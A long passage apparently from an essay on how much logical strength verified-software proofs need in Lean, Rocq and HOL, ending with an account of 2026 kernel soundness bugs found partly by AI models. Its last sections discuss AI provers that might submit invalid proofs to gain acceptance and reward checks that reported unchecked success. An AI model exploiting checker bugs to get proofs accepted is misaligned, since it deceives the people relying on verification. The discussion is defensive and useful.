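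The proof uses an exception to the ban on extracting data from proofs. A program may recurse along a relation if there is a proof that the relation has no infinite descending sequence. Carneiro constructed a recursion whose tree of calls follows the description of an ordinal, so that a program can return as a tree an ordinal that could previously only be described. If this works for every ordinal, replacement holds for the trees. If it fails at some ordinal, the sets below that level already satisfy ZF. ZF has a model in both cases. Anthropic's Claude models proposed several of the constructions and wrote most of the 2,000 lines of Lean, which Lean's kernel then checked. It is not known whether the theory proves ZF consistent without even excluded middle.

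This result matters for CompCert, which MTU Friedrichshafen has used to compile control software for emergency generators in nuclear power plants. CompCert's proof assumes excluded middle to argue that every program either finishes or runs forever. Carneiro expects his argument to carry over to Rocq, though nobody has yet confirmed this. If it does, the theory in which Rocq checked CompCert's proof is stronger than ZF.

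All these results concern idealised versions of the calculus. For example, Rocq simplifies the body of a recursive function before checking that the recursion terminates, and a reply in the forum discussion *Does proof of coq consistency need axiom of choice?* notes that neither of the two set-theoretic models it compares fully covers this check.

### Lean and set theory prove the same arithmetic

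Lean's standard library assumes the axiom of choice, which implies excluded middle. In *Lean4Lean* (2024), Carneiro cites his 2019 proof that Lean is consistent if ZFC with n inaccessible cardinals is consistent for every n. Werner's construction gives the converse, so Lean and this family of set theories are equiconsistent. Any Lean proof uses finitely many universes, so it needs only finitely many inaccessible cardinals.

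Equiconsistent theories can still prove different things about a controller. ZFC and ZFC plus the axiom "ZFC is inconsistent" are equiconsistent, but if they are consistent, the second proves the false statement that the sabotaged tank overflows. Bresolin and Mamino (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, ruled out such differences between Lean and set theory. They showed that a sentence of second-order arithmetic has a proof in Lean if and only if it has one in ZFC with some finite number of inaccessible cardinals.

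A theorem about natural numbers or sets of them can be carried from set theory to Lean in two steps. The first is to build Werner's trees in Lean with enough universes that every theorem of the set theory holds for the trees. The second is to prove in Lean that the natural numbers among the trees correspond exactly to the members of Lean's own type Nat, and that the sets of numbers correspond too, so the theorem also holds for Nat. Bresolin and Mamino formalised the second step in Lean. For the other direction, they used Carneiro's model of Lean in set theory and matched its numbers with those of set theory.

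The model's numbers must match Nat, because otherwise facts about them need not hold for Nat. For example, Lean can also construct a model of ZFC in which "ZFC is inconsistent" holds, because the model contains nonstandard numbers and one of them satisfies the model's definition of a code for a contradiction. Rute (2025) had asked *Do Lean and Set theory prove the same arithmetic facts?*, and the replies sketched much the same argument for first-order arithmetic.

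Since second-order arithmetic covers ordinary analysis, the result applies to ordinary plant models as well as to programs.

Mizar's set theory, Tarski–Grothendieck, is stronger than Lean's theory. It assumes that every set belongs to some set-theoretic universe, which implies that there are arbitrarily large inaccessible cardinals, and this is enough to prove Lean's theory consistent.

### A controller with 64 bits of state

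Verifying a typical controller takes almost none of this strength. Suppose a controller and a finite model of its plant together have 64 bits of state, and the controller reads a 16-bit sensor value in each cycle. One can list the starting states, add every state reachable from them in one cycle with any input, and repeat until no new states appear. If the final list contains no unsafe state, it is a safety invariant. Weak arithmetic can check by a finite calculation that no cycle leads out of the list, and a simple induction on the number of cycles completes the proof.

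Every true safety claim about such a controller has a proof of this kind, so incompleteness doesn't arise. The sabotaged tank isn't a counterexample, because its cycle counter can grow without limit. A 64-bit counter would eventually return to zero, and the program would test the same 2⁶⁴ numbers again.

But the calculation may take too long. There are 2⁸⁰ combinations of state and input here, and a computer checking a billion per second would need about 38 million years. The check of the ACAS X table, by comparison, covered 648 billion points, or about 2³⁹. Engineers avoid checking each combination by reasoning about many states at once, as the tank's invariant does in a single line. A plant model with real-valued positions has infinitely many states, so they cannot all be checked one by one, but the arithmetic in a proof like the car's still belongs to Tarski's decidable theory.

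### Why people use strong logics anyway

In 1936 Gödel announced that stronger theories can also shorten the proofs of theorems that weaker theories already prove. No computable function bounds how much shorter the proofs can become. Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski gave the following argument for this *speed-up theorem*.

Let T be a consistent theory that contains PA, and let A be a sentence that T does not prove. No computable function limits how much adding A to T as an axiom can shorten the proofs of T's theorems. With A as an axiom, "A or B" has a short proof for every sentence B, because it follows directly from A. If a computable function limited how much longer the shortest proof in T alone could be, a computer could determine whether T proves "A or B" by searching all proofs up to that limit. T proves "A or B" exactly when T together with "not A" proves B, so the computer could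 also decide which sentences follow from T and "not A". This is impossible, because that theory is consistent and contains PA, and every such theory is undecidable.

The sentences "A or B" are artificial, but George Boolos gave a more natural example in 1987. Its premises state that the number 1 has a property D, that x + 1 has D whenever x does, and that a function f satisfies equations like Ackermann's. The conclusion is that f(5, 5) has D. A first-order derivation must in effect go from 1 to f(5, 5) one step at a time, and has at least as many symbols as the value of a tower of 65,536 twos. A second-order derivation can define the set of numbers that have every property that holds of 1 and passes from each x to x + 1, then show that applying f to members of this set always gives another member. This derivation is short enough to write out by hand, and HOL, Rocq and Lean all allow it.

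Strong logics also make libraries easier to build and reuse. RCA₀ can prove that the differential equations in dL have solutions, but anyone working in it has to code every real number as a set of natural numbers and keep track of the coding throughout. In HOL, real numbers form a type, functions on them form another, and a theorem about lists applies to lists of sensor readings as well as lists of functions. The verified proof checker for dL uses Fabian Immler's existing Isabelle/HOL library on differential equations. In a weaker theory, Bohrer and his colleagues would have had to write thousands of lines of analysis themselves.

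### Friedman's conjecture

If people use strong logics for convenience, many of their theorems should also have proofs in much weaker theories. In 1999, Harvey Friedman took this idea to an extreme, conjecturing that every theorem in the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, whose statement concerns only finite objects has a proof in *elementary function arithmetic* (EFA). EFA, which is weaker than PRA, has addition, multiplication and exponentiation, but allows induction only for formulas in which every quantifier has an explicit bound.

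EFA can prove that a program always finishes only if a fixed number of nested exponentials bounds its output, so it can't prove that the Ackermann program finishes. It also can't prove some well-known theorems about finite objects. One is Szemerédi's regularity lemma, by which any large graph can be divided into a limited number of parts so that the edges between most pairs of parts look random. Timothy Gowers showed in 1997 that the number of parts needed can be a tower of exponentials whose height grows with the precision required. Theorems that EFA can't prove seem rare among those that mathematicians prove for reasons unrelated to logic.

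The conjecture is open, and one can only test it theorem by theorem. It holds for some deep results. In 1994 Charalampos Cornaros and Costas Dimitracopoulos proved the prime number theorem, which describes how primes thin out, in EFA. Fermat's Last Theorem is a harder test. According to Timothy Chow, who joined Hanson's discussion, Angus Macintyre has argued convincingly that finite approximations can replace the infinite objects in the known proof, which would turn it into a proof in PA. Nobody has carried this out in full.

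If Friedman is right, and if program verification resembles published mathematics in this respect, nearly everything engineers prove about software has a proof in EFA. This would change little for a controller with 64 bits of state, since enumeration already shows that a weak theory is enough. It would matter more for CompCert, because its theorem covers C programs of any length and no enumeration can settle it. The theorem would then have a proof that doesn't depend on whether sets of a certain size exist, so the proof would stand even if someone derived a contradiction from inaccessible cardinals. But the conjecture doesn't limit how long the proofs in EFA are, so engineers would still have reason to work in HOL or Rocq.

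### Reading the strength of a Lean proof

Lean can list the axioms used in a proof, but as Hanson pointed out, the list is a poor measure of the strength the proof uses, because much of a type theory's strength is in its rules. A fully constructive proof that PA is consistent would have an empty list. Carneiro's proof about ZF also has an empty list, because excluded middle is a hypothesis of the theorem, not an axiom.

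The number of universes a proof uses is a better guide to the strength it needs. In *Theory of Lean with n universes*, a discussion started by Rute (2024), Carneiro imagined a kernel that stops with an error whenever it encounters a universe above the nth. If that kernel still accepts a proof, ZFC with about n inaccessible cardinals proves the theorem. The count has to include universes that appear only while the kernel compares types, since the text of the proof may not mention them. Carneiro once wrote a program to count universes for Lean's previous version. By its count, Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, uses only four or five, but even a trivial statement about the empty set uses that many.

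Such a count gives an upper bound, which can be far too high. Hanson's example was Sky Wilshaw's Lean proof of the consistency of New Foundations, a set theory that W. V. Quine proposed in 1937. A universe count would suggest that the proof needs ZFC with several inaccessible cardinals, but Hanson recalled that Randall Holmes, who found the original proof, believes it needs less than ZFC. Andrew Wiles's original proof of Fermat's Last Theorem uses no inaccessible cardinals. Kevin Buzzard, who is formalising the theorem in Lean, said that his proof will use them only because of the software.

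Counting the universes a proof uses cannot distinguish between theories weaker than ZFC. The tank's five linear facts need only Presburger arithmetic. In Lean they are statements about Nat, which belongs to the lowest universe, Type₀, so the count is at least one. But that universe already comes with impredicative propositions and unrestricted function types, and the theorems that translate Lean into set theory use at least ZFC. A proof in Presburger arithmetic can therefore have the same count as one that needs all of HOL.

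Even showing that a Lean proof needs no more than ZFC is difficult. We can't avoid the need for an inaccessible cardinal by interpreting Type₀ as the collection of all sets, because Lean treats functions into Type₀ as ordinary objects, for instance in its definition of a group, and ZFC has no such objects for the collection of all sets. A theorem's logical form doesn't show that ZFC is enough either, since Fermat's Last Theorem and the consistency of ZFC are both Π1 claims, but ZFC cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent.

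Carneiro therefore wants to interpret universes as smaller sets that ZFC can prove exist. These sets lack some of the closure properties of a true universe, so a program would have to check that the proof never uses the missing ones. In October 2025 Hanson suggested a sequence of such sets in which forming a function type can move a construction up one level, but he was not hopeful that it would work in practice. *Can ZFC model restricted Lean?* (Olšák, 2025) asks whether ZFC can model Lean without choice and inductive types, which are types defined by listing how to construct their members. Olšák and Carneiro tried to limit the size of every type, as HOL's standard model does, but did not settle how to exclude functions from Type₀ to Type₀ that exceed every limit.

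Doing set theory inside Lean does not lower the count. *ZFLean* (2026) provides tools for reasoning directly about ZFC's sets in Lean, but its theorems are Lean theorems about one model of ZFC. They are not derivations in ZFC, because in that model any property expressible in Lean defines a subset of a given set, even if no formula of ZFC expresses it.

A more direct way to show that a theorem needs less than ZFC is to prove it again in a weaker proof assistant. Chow asked in October 2025 how much of Mathlib one could translate semi-automatically into HOL Light. If HOL Light's kernel accepts a translated proof, the theorem is provable in HOL, however many universes its Lean proof used.

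## When consistency is enough for a guarantee

Translating a Lean proof into HOL Light takes work, so engineers will often have only the Lean version. Lean's theory is as strong as ZFC with inaccessible cardinals, and some people doubt that such cardinals exist. But even someone who thinks the axioms are false can rely on a safety proof in Lean if they accept that the axioms are consistent.

### From consistency to safety

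Suppose a theory T proves the basic axioms of arithmetic and also proves that the tank never overflows. If T is consistent, then the tank really never overflows, as the following argument shows.

1. The claim is Π1. For every n, a simulation of n cycles ends with a level of at most 100.
2. If the claim is false, there is a particular n for which the simulation ends above 100.
3. This simulation is a finite calculation with whole numbers, so the basic axioms are enough to prove its result. T therefore proves that the tank overflows.
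4. Since T also proves that the tank never overflows, T is inconsistent.

The argument doesn't depend on T's other axioms. They can be about inaccessible cardinals, or even be false. If PA is consistent, the theory PA + "PA is inconsistent" has a false axiom, but every safety claim it proves is true.

No assumption weaker than consistency is enough to guarantee all safety proofs, because an inconsistent theory proves 0 = 1 and with it every false safety claim. *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting* (2023) recalls that an arithmetic much weaker than PRA can prove that T is consistent if and only if every universal claim T proves is true, as long as the check in the claim is quick to compute.

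The argument goes back to David Hilbert, who wanted to justify mathematics about infinite objects by proving it consistent with elementary, "finitary" methods. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hilbert's Program*, he distinguished *real* propositions, which one can verify by calculation, from *ideal* ones, which he compared to the imaginary numbers. Consistency secures the truth of Π1 claims, so they escape Hermann Weyl's 1925 objection that Hilbert wanted to "secure not truth, but the consistency of analysis". But Gödel's second incompleteness theorem ruled out the elementary consistency proof, so the consistency of set theory remains an assumption. The main evidence for it is that mathematicians have worked with inaccessible cardinals for nearly a century without deriving a contradiction.

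Craig Smoryński argued that Gödel's first theorem already defeats Hilbert's program, because ideal mathematics proves real claims that real mathematics cannot prove. Michael Detlefsen replied that ideal mathematics only has to avoid conflict with real mathematics. An engineer can side with Detlefsen, since a safety claim only has to be true, whether or not a weaker theory also proves it. The proof for the sabotaged tank is an odd case. That tank's safety depends only on the consistency of ZFC, and anyone who grants that ZFC with an inaccessible cardinal is consistent has already granted that ZFC is.

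The argument also covers controllers that read inputs. *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms*, by Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, models a program as a machine that reads a possibly infinite input tape. One of its example policies is that the program never writes to the part of a disk that the computer starts from. There are uncountably many infinite tapes, but by the time a program breaks this policy it has read only finitely many symbols. One number can encode those symbols, so the claim that the program obeys the policy on every tape is still Π1.

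### Termination needs Σ1-soundness

Suppose T proves that a routine finishes, but the routine actually runs forever. No finite calculation reveals the error, and T need not prove that the routine runs forever, so T can be consistent and still wrong.

Suppose the tank has a drain valve that opens when a program searching for a contradiction in PA halts. The theory PA + "PA is inconsistent" proves that the valve eventually opens, but if PA is consistent, it never does. The theory also proves of each particular number that it does not encode a contradiction in PA. These theorems don't contradict each other outright, because the theory proves that some number encodes a contradiction without proving this of any particular number. If it proved that the valve opens within a million cycles, it would be inconsistent, because it can refute that claim by a finite calculation. So when a proof says the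 valve opens by a fixed deadline, the consistency of the theory is enough to guarantee that it does.

A theory is *Σ1-sound*, or *1-consistent*, if every Σ1 claim it proves is true. So if the theory proves that a program halts on a particular input, the program does halt on it. Σ1-soundness also guarantees that every Π2 claim the theory proves is true. If the theory proves that a routine finishes on every input, it also proves, for each input, that the routine finishes on that input. These are all Σ1 claims, so they are true.

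Equivalently, T is Σ1-sound if adding any true Π1 claim as an axiom leaves it consistent. This matters when engineers combine proofs from different theories. Safety theorems from two consistent theories are true, so they cannot conflict. But a termination theorem from one consistent theory can contradict a safety theorem from another. For example, PA + "PA is inconsistent" proves that a search for a contradiction in PA halts, while ZFC proves that it never does.

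Hilbert's method would have established Σ1-soundness. He replaced "there is an x such that A(x)" with a term εx A(x), which stands for some number that satisfies A if there is one. *Hilbert's Program and Infinity* (2026) describes his hope of then transforming derivations in the full system into finitary ones. In *The Collapse of the Hilbert Program*, Kripke (2021) notes that the Hilbert school expected to replace every such term in a proof with a numeral, making each line true. For a proof that a program halts, this would produce a number that encodes the finished run. Kripke shows that a system would be inconsistent if it could prove that the method always works for its own proofs.

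Σ1-soundness is a much stronger assumption than consistency. According to *On the inevitability of the consistency operator* (2017), adding the axiom "EFA is Σ1-sound" to elementary function arithmetic (EFA) yields the same Π1 theorems as adding infinitely many consistency axioms: "EFA is consistent", "EFA with the previous axiom is consistent", and so on. *Proof Lengths for Instances of the Paris-Harrington Principle* (2016) states that IΣ1, the part of PA with induction only for Σ1 formulas, is Σ1-sound if and only if the computation of a certain function, which grows about as fast as Ackermann's, terminates on every input. The same holds for the parts of PA with more induction, but with faster-growing functions.

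Evidence for Σ1-soundness is also harder to find. If a theory is inconsistent, someone can in principle find the contradiction and show it to others. If it is consistent but not Σ1-sound, it proves that some program halts when it actually runs forever, and nobody watching that program could distinguish it from one that halts after a long time. A century without a contradiction is therefore weaker evidence for Σ1-soundness than for consistency. Most people who believe that ZFC is Σ1-sound believe it because they think its axioms are true.

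### A Lean proof of the twin prime conjecture

Bresolin and Mamino illustrate their theorem about Lean and set theory with the twin prime conjecture, which states that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. They imagine a mathematician who sees a Lean proof of this formula, in which all variables are natural numbers:

∀a ∃b ∀c ∀d ((c + 2)(d + 2) ≠ a + b and (c + 2)(d + 2) ≠ a + b + 2)

The factors c + 2 and d + 2 are always at least 2. So the formula means that, however large a is, there is a number a + b such that neither a + b nor a + b + 2 is a product of two such factors. When a is at least 2, both numbers are therefore prime.

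The mathematician accepts ZFC with inaccessible cardinals, and so accepts that Lean is consistent. But the conjecture is Π2, because one can test in finite time whether any given a and b are prime. Lean's consistency alone is therefore no reason to believe it. Bresolin and Mamino argue that the mathematician should believe it anyway, because the Lean proof shows that a proof in set theory exists.

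The argument uses Carneiro's model of Lean, which assigns a set to each type and an element of that set to each expression of the type. The set for a proposition is either empty or contains exactly one element, a fixed object that stands for a proof. The Lean proof of the conjecture is an expression whose type is the conjecture, so the model assigns it an element of the conjecture's set. That set is therefore not empty, provided enough of the levels that interpret Lean's universes end at inaccessible cardinals.

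We still have to show that the set is non-empty only if the conjecture holds for the natural numbers of set theory. The numbers in the model correspond one to one with those of set theory, and the correspondence preserves zero, successor, addition and multiplication, so the same equations hold in both. Induction on the structure of the formula extends this to formulas built with "implies", "for all" and "there is". ZFC with enough inaccessible cardinals therefore proves the conjecture, and anyone who accepts those axioms should accept it too.

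A sceptic who grants only that those axioms are consistent should accept the safety theorems proved in Lean. The sceptic would also have to grant that the axioms are Σ1-sound before having reason to believe a Lean proof of the twin prime conjecture.

The Lean formula must also mean what the mathematician takes it to mean. Bresolin and Mamino therefore require the conventional translations, which use Lean's own type Nat in Lean and the usual natural numbers in set theory. Translating into Lean is little more than copying the formula.

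This direction of their theorem, from Lean to set theory, has been proved only on paper. Proving it in Lean would not help much, because the mathematician is asking whether to trust Lean. Bresolin and Mamino suggest formalising Carneiro's model in Isabelle/ZF, a version of Isabelle based on set theory. A program could then translate Lean proofs about numbers into set-theoretic proofs that Isabelle/ZF can check independently. Alexander Krauss and Andreas Schropp built a similar translator for Isabelle/HOL in 2010, but it is uncertain whether one for Lean would be practical.

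### Real-valued states and disturbances

The car must stop before a point m, and its starting position and speed can be any real numbers. If a safety claim about the car is false, the only counterexamples might be irrational, and a search through all fractions would miss them.

Suppose a controller divides by x² − 2, where x is a real-valued starting state, and the claim is that it never divides by zero. The claim is false when x is √2, but no fraction is a counterexample, because √2 is irrational. Tarski's theory of the reals still refutes the claim, since x² − 2 is negative at 1 and positive at 2 and so must be zero somewhere in between. Because the theory is complete, it refutes every false claim about real numbers that uses only polynomials and comparisons. A consistent theory that includes Tarski's axioms therefore proves no such false claim.

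The car's safety claim fits this pattern. After a fixed number n of decisions, the car's position is a polynomial in the starting values, the accelerations and the times between decisions. Tarski's algorithm can therefore check the sentence "The car is safe through n decisions from every permitted starting state." The full safety claim states that this check succeeds for every n, so it is Π1.

If the plant's equations have solutions with sines, Tarski's theory doesn't apply, but continuity can often be used instead. Suppose the level of a tank rises above 100 from some starting state. If a small change in the starting state changes the level only slightly, a nearby state with rational coordinates also leads to an overflow, and a simulation with error bounds can confirm it. This can fail when the controller switches at an exact threshold, because a tiny change in the starting state may then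 lead to a quite different run.

Wind is a harder case because it is a function of time, so "the car stops in time whatever the wind" is a claim about all functions within some bounds. For many plants, if a wind is dangerous, so is some approximation to it that is constant on each of finitely many time intervals and takes only rational values. Such a wind has a finite description, so the claim is again Π1.

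No such approximation exists for arbitrary functions from real numbers to real numbers, and consistency is not enough for claims about all of them. An example comes from the continuum hypothesis, which states that every infinite set of real numbers is the same size as either the set of natural numbers or the set of all real numbers. In ZFC, its negation is equivalent to the claim that no function from reals to reals encodes a certain kind of ordering of the real numbers. Kurt Gödel and Paul Cohen showed that if ZFC is consistent, it remains consistent when either the hypothesis or its negation is added. One of the resulting theories proves the claim and the other refutes it, so if the claim has a truth value, one of them proves something false.

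Bresolin and Mamino's theorem doesn't cover such claims either, because second-order arithmetic cannot quantify over all functions from reals to reals. In the discussion that Rute started, Hanson sketched a stronger version that would cover them. But even if Lean and set theory prove the same claims about arbitrary functions, they could both be wrong. An engineer can avoid the problem by considering only continuous disturbances. The values of a continuous function at rational times determine the whole function, so a set of natural numbers can encode it, and second-order arithmetic is enough.

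### If the theory is inconsistent

Every statement is derivable in an inconsistent system, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. Suppose T proves both A and "not A". From A it follows that "A, or the tank never overflows", and with "not A" this gives "the tank never overflows". The same steps prove that the tank does overflow, and a correct kernel would accept both proofs. The existence of a proof in T is then no evidence for a safety claim, because the claim's negation also has a proof.

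One can reply that a particular proof may be good even if the theory it uses is inconsistent. Shipman (2018), in *proof assistants and foundations of mathematics*, was responding to a remark that many mathematicians work in something like naive set theory, which is known to be inconsistent. He thought the remark unfair because these mathematicians never take the steps that lead to 0 = 1, and those steps may not belong to the theory they use. In his view, one could formalise everything that mathematicians outside logic and set theory use in their everyday work in ZFC with inaccessible cardinals.

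The best-known example is Gottlob Frege's attempt to derive arithmetic from logic, whose first volume appeared in 1893. In 1902 Bertrand Russell found that one of Frege's axioms, Basic Law V, leads to a contradiction. It permits the set of all sets that are not members of themselves, which is a member of itself exactly when it is not. But to derive arithmetic, Frege needed the law only to prove the principle that two collections have the same number of members exactly when their members can be paired off. Logicians later showed that this principle yields the axioms of arithmetic without Basic Law V, and that it is consistent if second-order arithmetic is.

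Per Martin-Löf's first type theory, from 1971, had a type of all types that was a member of itself. Jean-Yves Girard derived a contradiction from it, and Martin-Löf replaced it with a series of universes. A proof in the old theory still works if one can assign a universe to each mention of "type" so that every universe belongs only to higher ones. No such assignment exists for Girard's derivation. Rocq automatically checks for an assignment of this kind when users write "Type" without a level.

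In both cases, people can trust the old theorems because they have new proofs in a consistent theory. Without a new proof, it is hard to know whether the old one depends on the contradiction, since it can do so without containing the line 0 = 1. Shipman's reply is also more convincing about mathematicians, who understand what they are proving, than about automatic provers, which return any derivation they find.

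Even an inconsistent theory can guarantee safety for a limited time if its shortest contradiction is long enough. *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting* defines restricted consistency statements, which rule out only contradictions below a given size. Suppose the tank's safety proof has a million lines, and deriving the result of each simulated cycle takes 100 more. An overflow in cycle n would produce a contradiction of about 1,000,000 + 100n lines. If the theory has no contradiction shorter than 10¹⁵ lines, the tank is safe for about 10¹³ cycles, or more than 30,000 years at ten cycles per second. Frege's system gives no such guarantee, because its contradiction takes only a few lines. Nobody knows how to establish such a bound for ZFC without assuming that ZFC is consistent.

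## Bugs found in proof checkers and in verified programs

A verified controller can still fail if an axiom is false, if the checker accepted an invalid proof, or if a valid proof leaves out something that matters. A contradiction in the axioms would do the most damage, but no one has found one in the axioms about numbers, functions and sets behind HOL, Rocq or Lean. Bugs in checkers have allowed proofs of false statements, mostly in demonstrations. Most failures found in verified programs came from code and assumptions that the proofs did not cover.

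### Definitions and compilers as sources of false axioms

Every definition adds an axiom, so a proof assistant has to reject definitions that could cause a contradiction. In 2015 Ondřej Kunčar and Andrei Popescu showed that Isabelle/HOL did not reject all of them. A user could declare a truth value c without defining it, define a type T whose members are c and "true", and only then define c as "T has more than one member". If c is true, T has one member, so c is false. If c is false, T has two members, so c is true. Isabelle's check for circular definitions missed this circularity because it runs through a type. The fault was in the check rather than in HOL's basic axioms, and the developers extended the check.

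Lean has accepted a plainly false axiom about a compiler. The optional command native_decide proves a claim by compiling a test and running it, and each use adds an axiom stating that the compiled program's answer is correct. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes a case, found by the security firm Trail of Bits, where the answer was wrong. When Lean's string-slicing function is used to take one byte of a text at an extremely large position, its logical definition gives the empty text, but the compiled code returned the whole text. Lean could therefore be used to prove both that the result was empty and that it was not, and Fermat's Last Theorem followed in a few lines.

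Lean lists the extra axiom when a user asks what a proof depends on, so anyone who accepts only its three standard axioms would have rejected this proof. According to *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026), other known compiler bugs have also yielded proofs of False through native_decide. Running a program can refute the axioms that native_decide adds, unlike an axiom about inaccessible cardinals.

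### The kernel bugs of 2026

In March 2026, Tristan Stérin had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 look for proofs of False, a proposition that implies every other. The model found seven in Rocq and two in nanoda, an independent checker for Lean proofs that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. It found none in Lean's official kernel, but this was weak evidence that the kernel was sound, because the kernel already contained a bug that people found in July. VulnCheck's security advisory *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections* lists every version of Lean 4 before 4.32.2 as vulnerable to that bug.

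Patrick Hulin found a different kernel bug with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the developers fixed it on 22 July in Lean 4.32.1. A definition may only mention variables that it introduces itself. The kernel enforced this rule for ordinary definitions and theorems, but not for *opaque* definitions, whose content later proofs cannot inspect. Exploiting the bug required a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel. The programs that Lean users write to build proofs do run there, but the developers pointed out that a malicious one already had more direct ways to make Lean accept a bad proof.

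Three days later, Ramana Kumar published what looked like a disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. Lothar Collatz conjectured that every positive whole number N eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly replace it with N/2 when it is even and 3N + 1 when it is odd. Kumar's proof had no declared gaps, and both Lean's kernel and a week-old copy of nanoda accepted it.

In the *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, traced the bug to the kernel's handling of nested types, such as a type of trees in which each node holds a list of smaller trees. The kernel replaces "list of trees" with an auxiliary type that it generates. If the outer type had a parameter that its data never mentioned, this replacement removed the parameter before the kernel had checked it. The parameter could therefore contain an expression with a type error,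 which could then be used to prove False. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's file to a short proof of False and reported it. The developers had a fix an hour later and released it the same day in Lean 4.32.2.

Nanoda checked the parameter, but the older copy had an unrelated bug. It did not verify the structure's name when an expression extracted a component from a structure. Kumar's proof contained such an expression in the place that Lean's kernel never inspected. Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug, and a fix had appeared about a week before the report on Lean's kernel. De Moura calls the Lean bug "an implementation bug, not a hole in Lean's meta-theory", meaning that the kernel did not correctly follow Lean's logic.

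In August Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported three more routes to False, which he had found with the company's internal models. Lean 4.33.1 first closed them on 21 August, and the notes for Lean 4.34.0 explain the causes:

- The kernel often has to decide whether two expressions are equal by definition. It stored its positive answers in groups, so after confirming a = b and b = c it also reported a = c, even where its direct test would have answered no. Answers therefore depended on earlier questions, and a crafted input used this to make the kernel generate a recursion rule that disagreed with the rule's own type.
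- When the kernel could not determine whether an expression was a proposition, it answered no, although it should have rejected the expression. The ban on extracting data from proofs then did not apply.
- Lean counts how many places refer to each object in memory. On a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, an input could make this 32-bit count overflow, so that Lean reused memory that was still in use.

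The table compares how the checkers handled these bugs.

| Bug | Checkers that it could fool | Checkers that were not fooled |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared variable in an opaque definition | the official kernel, with malicious code in the same process | the official kernel, reading an exported proof |
| Unchecked parameter of a nested type | the official kernel, lean4lean, and older copies of nanoda through their own bug | current nanoda |
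| Equality test that depends on earlier questions | the official kernel | nanoda, lean-inductive-models |
| Wrong answer about propositions | the official kernel, nanoda | lean4lean, as Lean's developers believe |
| Overflowing count of references | the official kernel | nanoda and other kernels that do not use Lean's runtime |

Lean4lean is Carneiro's checker, written in Lean. It had the same bug in nested types as the official kernel because it ports the kernel's code for them.

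All three of Selsam's routes require deliberately constructed input, so an engineer who writes a controller's proof in the ordinary way is very unlikely to hit one by accident. The danger is greater when the proof comes from a person or AI system that gains from having it accepted.

### Small kernels

Robin Milner introduced the small-kernel design in the 1970s for a proof assistant called LCF. In this design, theorems are values of a special data type, and only a few trusted functions, which carry out the rules of inference, can create them. The rest of the system can be large and full of bugs, because it can obtain a theorem only by calling those functions.

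HOL4, HOL Light and Isabelle follow this design, and their kernels have no built-in rules for types such as trees. When a user defines such a type, code outside the kernel constructs it from simpler material and proves its properties. A bug in that code may make the construction fail, but it cannot produce a false theorem. A mistake like the one behind the Collatz "disproof" would therefore have been harmless in these systems.

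Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, criticised Lean on this point in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, on his blog Machine Logic. He wrote that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle too, and that for all he knew someone would find another the next day.

A small kernel leaves less room for mistakes about the logic, but it still depends on the software beneath it. The overflowing count was an error in Lean's memory management, and it would also have affected a kernel of a few hundred lines running on the same runtime. Lean also depends on a library for its arithmetic. Until August, its portable Linux releases used an old version of GMP, a widely used library for large whole numbers. That version has bugs that can make Lean produce unsound results in rare cases.

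Lean cannot simply remove inductive types from its kernel, because they are part of its logic. But *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that Lean's developers have begun to simplify that logic to make checkers easier to write.

### Exported proofs and independent checkers

An LCF system does not have to keep a proof once it has the theorem. Lean and Rocq build each proof as an expression, which a user can save to a file and check with another program. One advantage, according to the course text *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion*, is that this final check gives a second opinion on whatever produced the proof. The text adds that neither design is automatically sound.

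Lean's developers recommend a tool called comparator for checking suspicious proofs. The user writes the theorem's statement in a trusted file. Comparator builds the proof in an isolated environment and exports it, then runs a kernel on the exported file outside that environment, where the proof's own code cannot interfere. It also checks that the proved statement matches the user's.

This procedure stops Hulin's attack, since the malicious program never shares a process with the kernel that does the checking. It did not stop the attack through nested types, because the faulty type is part of the exported file. Lean 4.33.0, released on 10 August, fixes five soundness bugs, including the two from July, and a possible sixth. Two of the five could mislead users of comparator. An earlier edition of Lean's manual noted that comparator used only the official kernel. The later edition uses the term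 "gold standard" only for comparator combined with external checkers.

De Moura proposes using many checkers to guard against kernel bugs. In a talk in June 2026, Lean's developers argued that disagreement between independent kernels exposes bugs that using either one alone would miss. They run the Lean Kernel Arena, which tests checkers on valid and invalid proofs and ranks them first by how few invalid proofs they accept. By December it had 36 checkers. After the Collatz case, de Moura said that the method still works, because getting an invalid proof past two checkers had required two distinct bugs, but that users need current versions of both checkers.

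A second checker adds less if it is likely to fail on the same proofs as the first. Suppose each of two checkers wrongly accepts one invalid proof in a thousand. If their errors are unrelated, both accept only one in a million. But the errors are related if one checker copies code from the other, as lean4lean did, or if two programmers make the same mistake, as apparently happened with propositions in the official kernel and nanoda. Someone who knows a bug in each checker can also combine the bugs in one proof that both accept, whatever their error rates. Paulson's point also applies, because every independent checker has to implement the same large logic correctly.

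A kernel can catch errors only in the proofs it checks. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* reports that before version 4.20.0, Lean's proof-search command "apply?" could report success without producing a theorem that had passed the kernel. The paper recommends using the strictest available checking in the rewards that train AI provers. Breitner, who works on Lean, wrote in December 2026 that he had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unless someone had explicitly asked it to.

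The defences were tested on a large scale in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge released an AI-written Lean proof, 17 million lines long, of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, reports that dozens of people compiled the proof and obtained the same exported file, and that several checkers written in different languages accepted that file. Two separate tools confirmed that the theorem proved was exactly the statement in Mathlib. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded that the main theorems depend only on the three standard axioms, and that the checker nanoda checked the whole file in less than half an hour.

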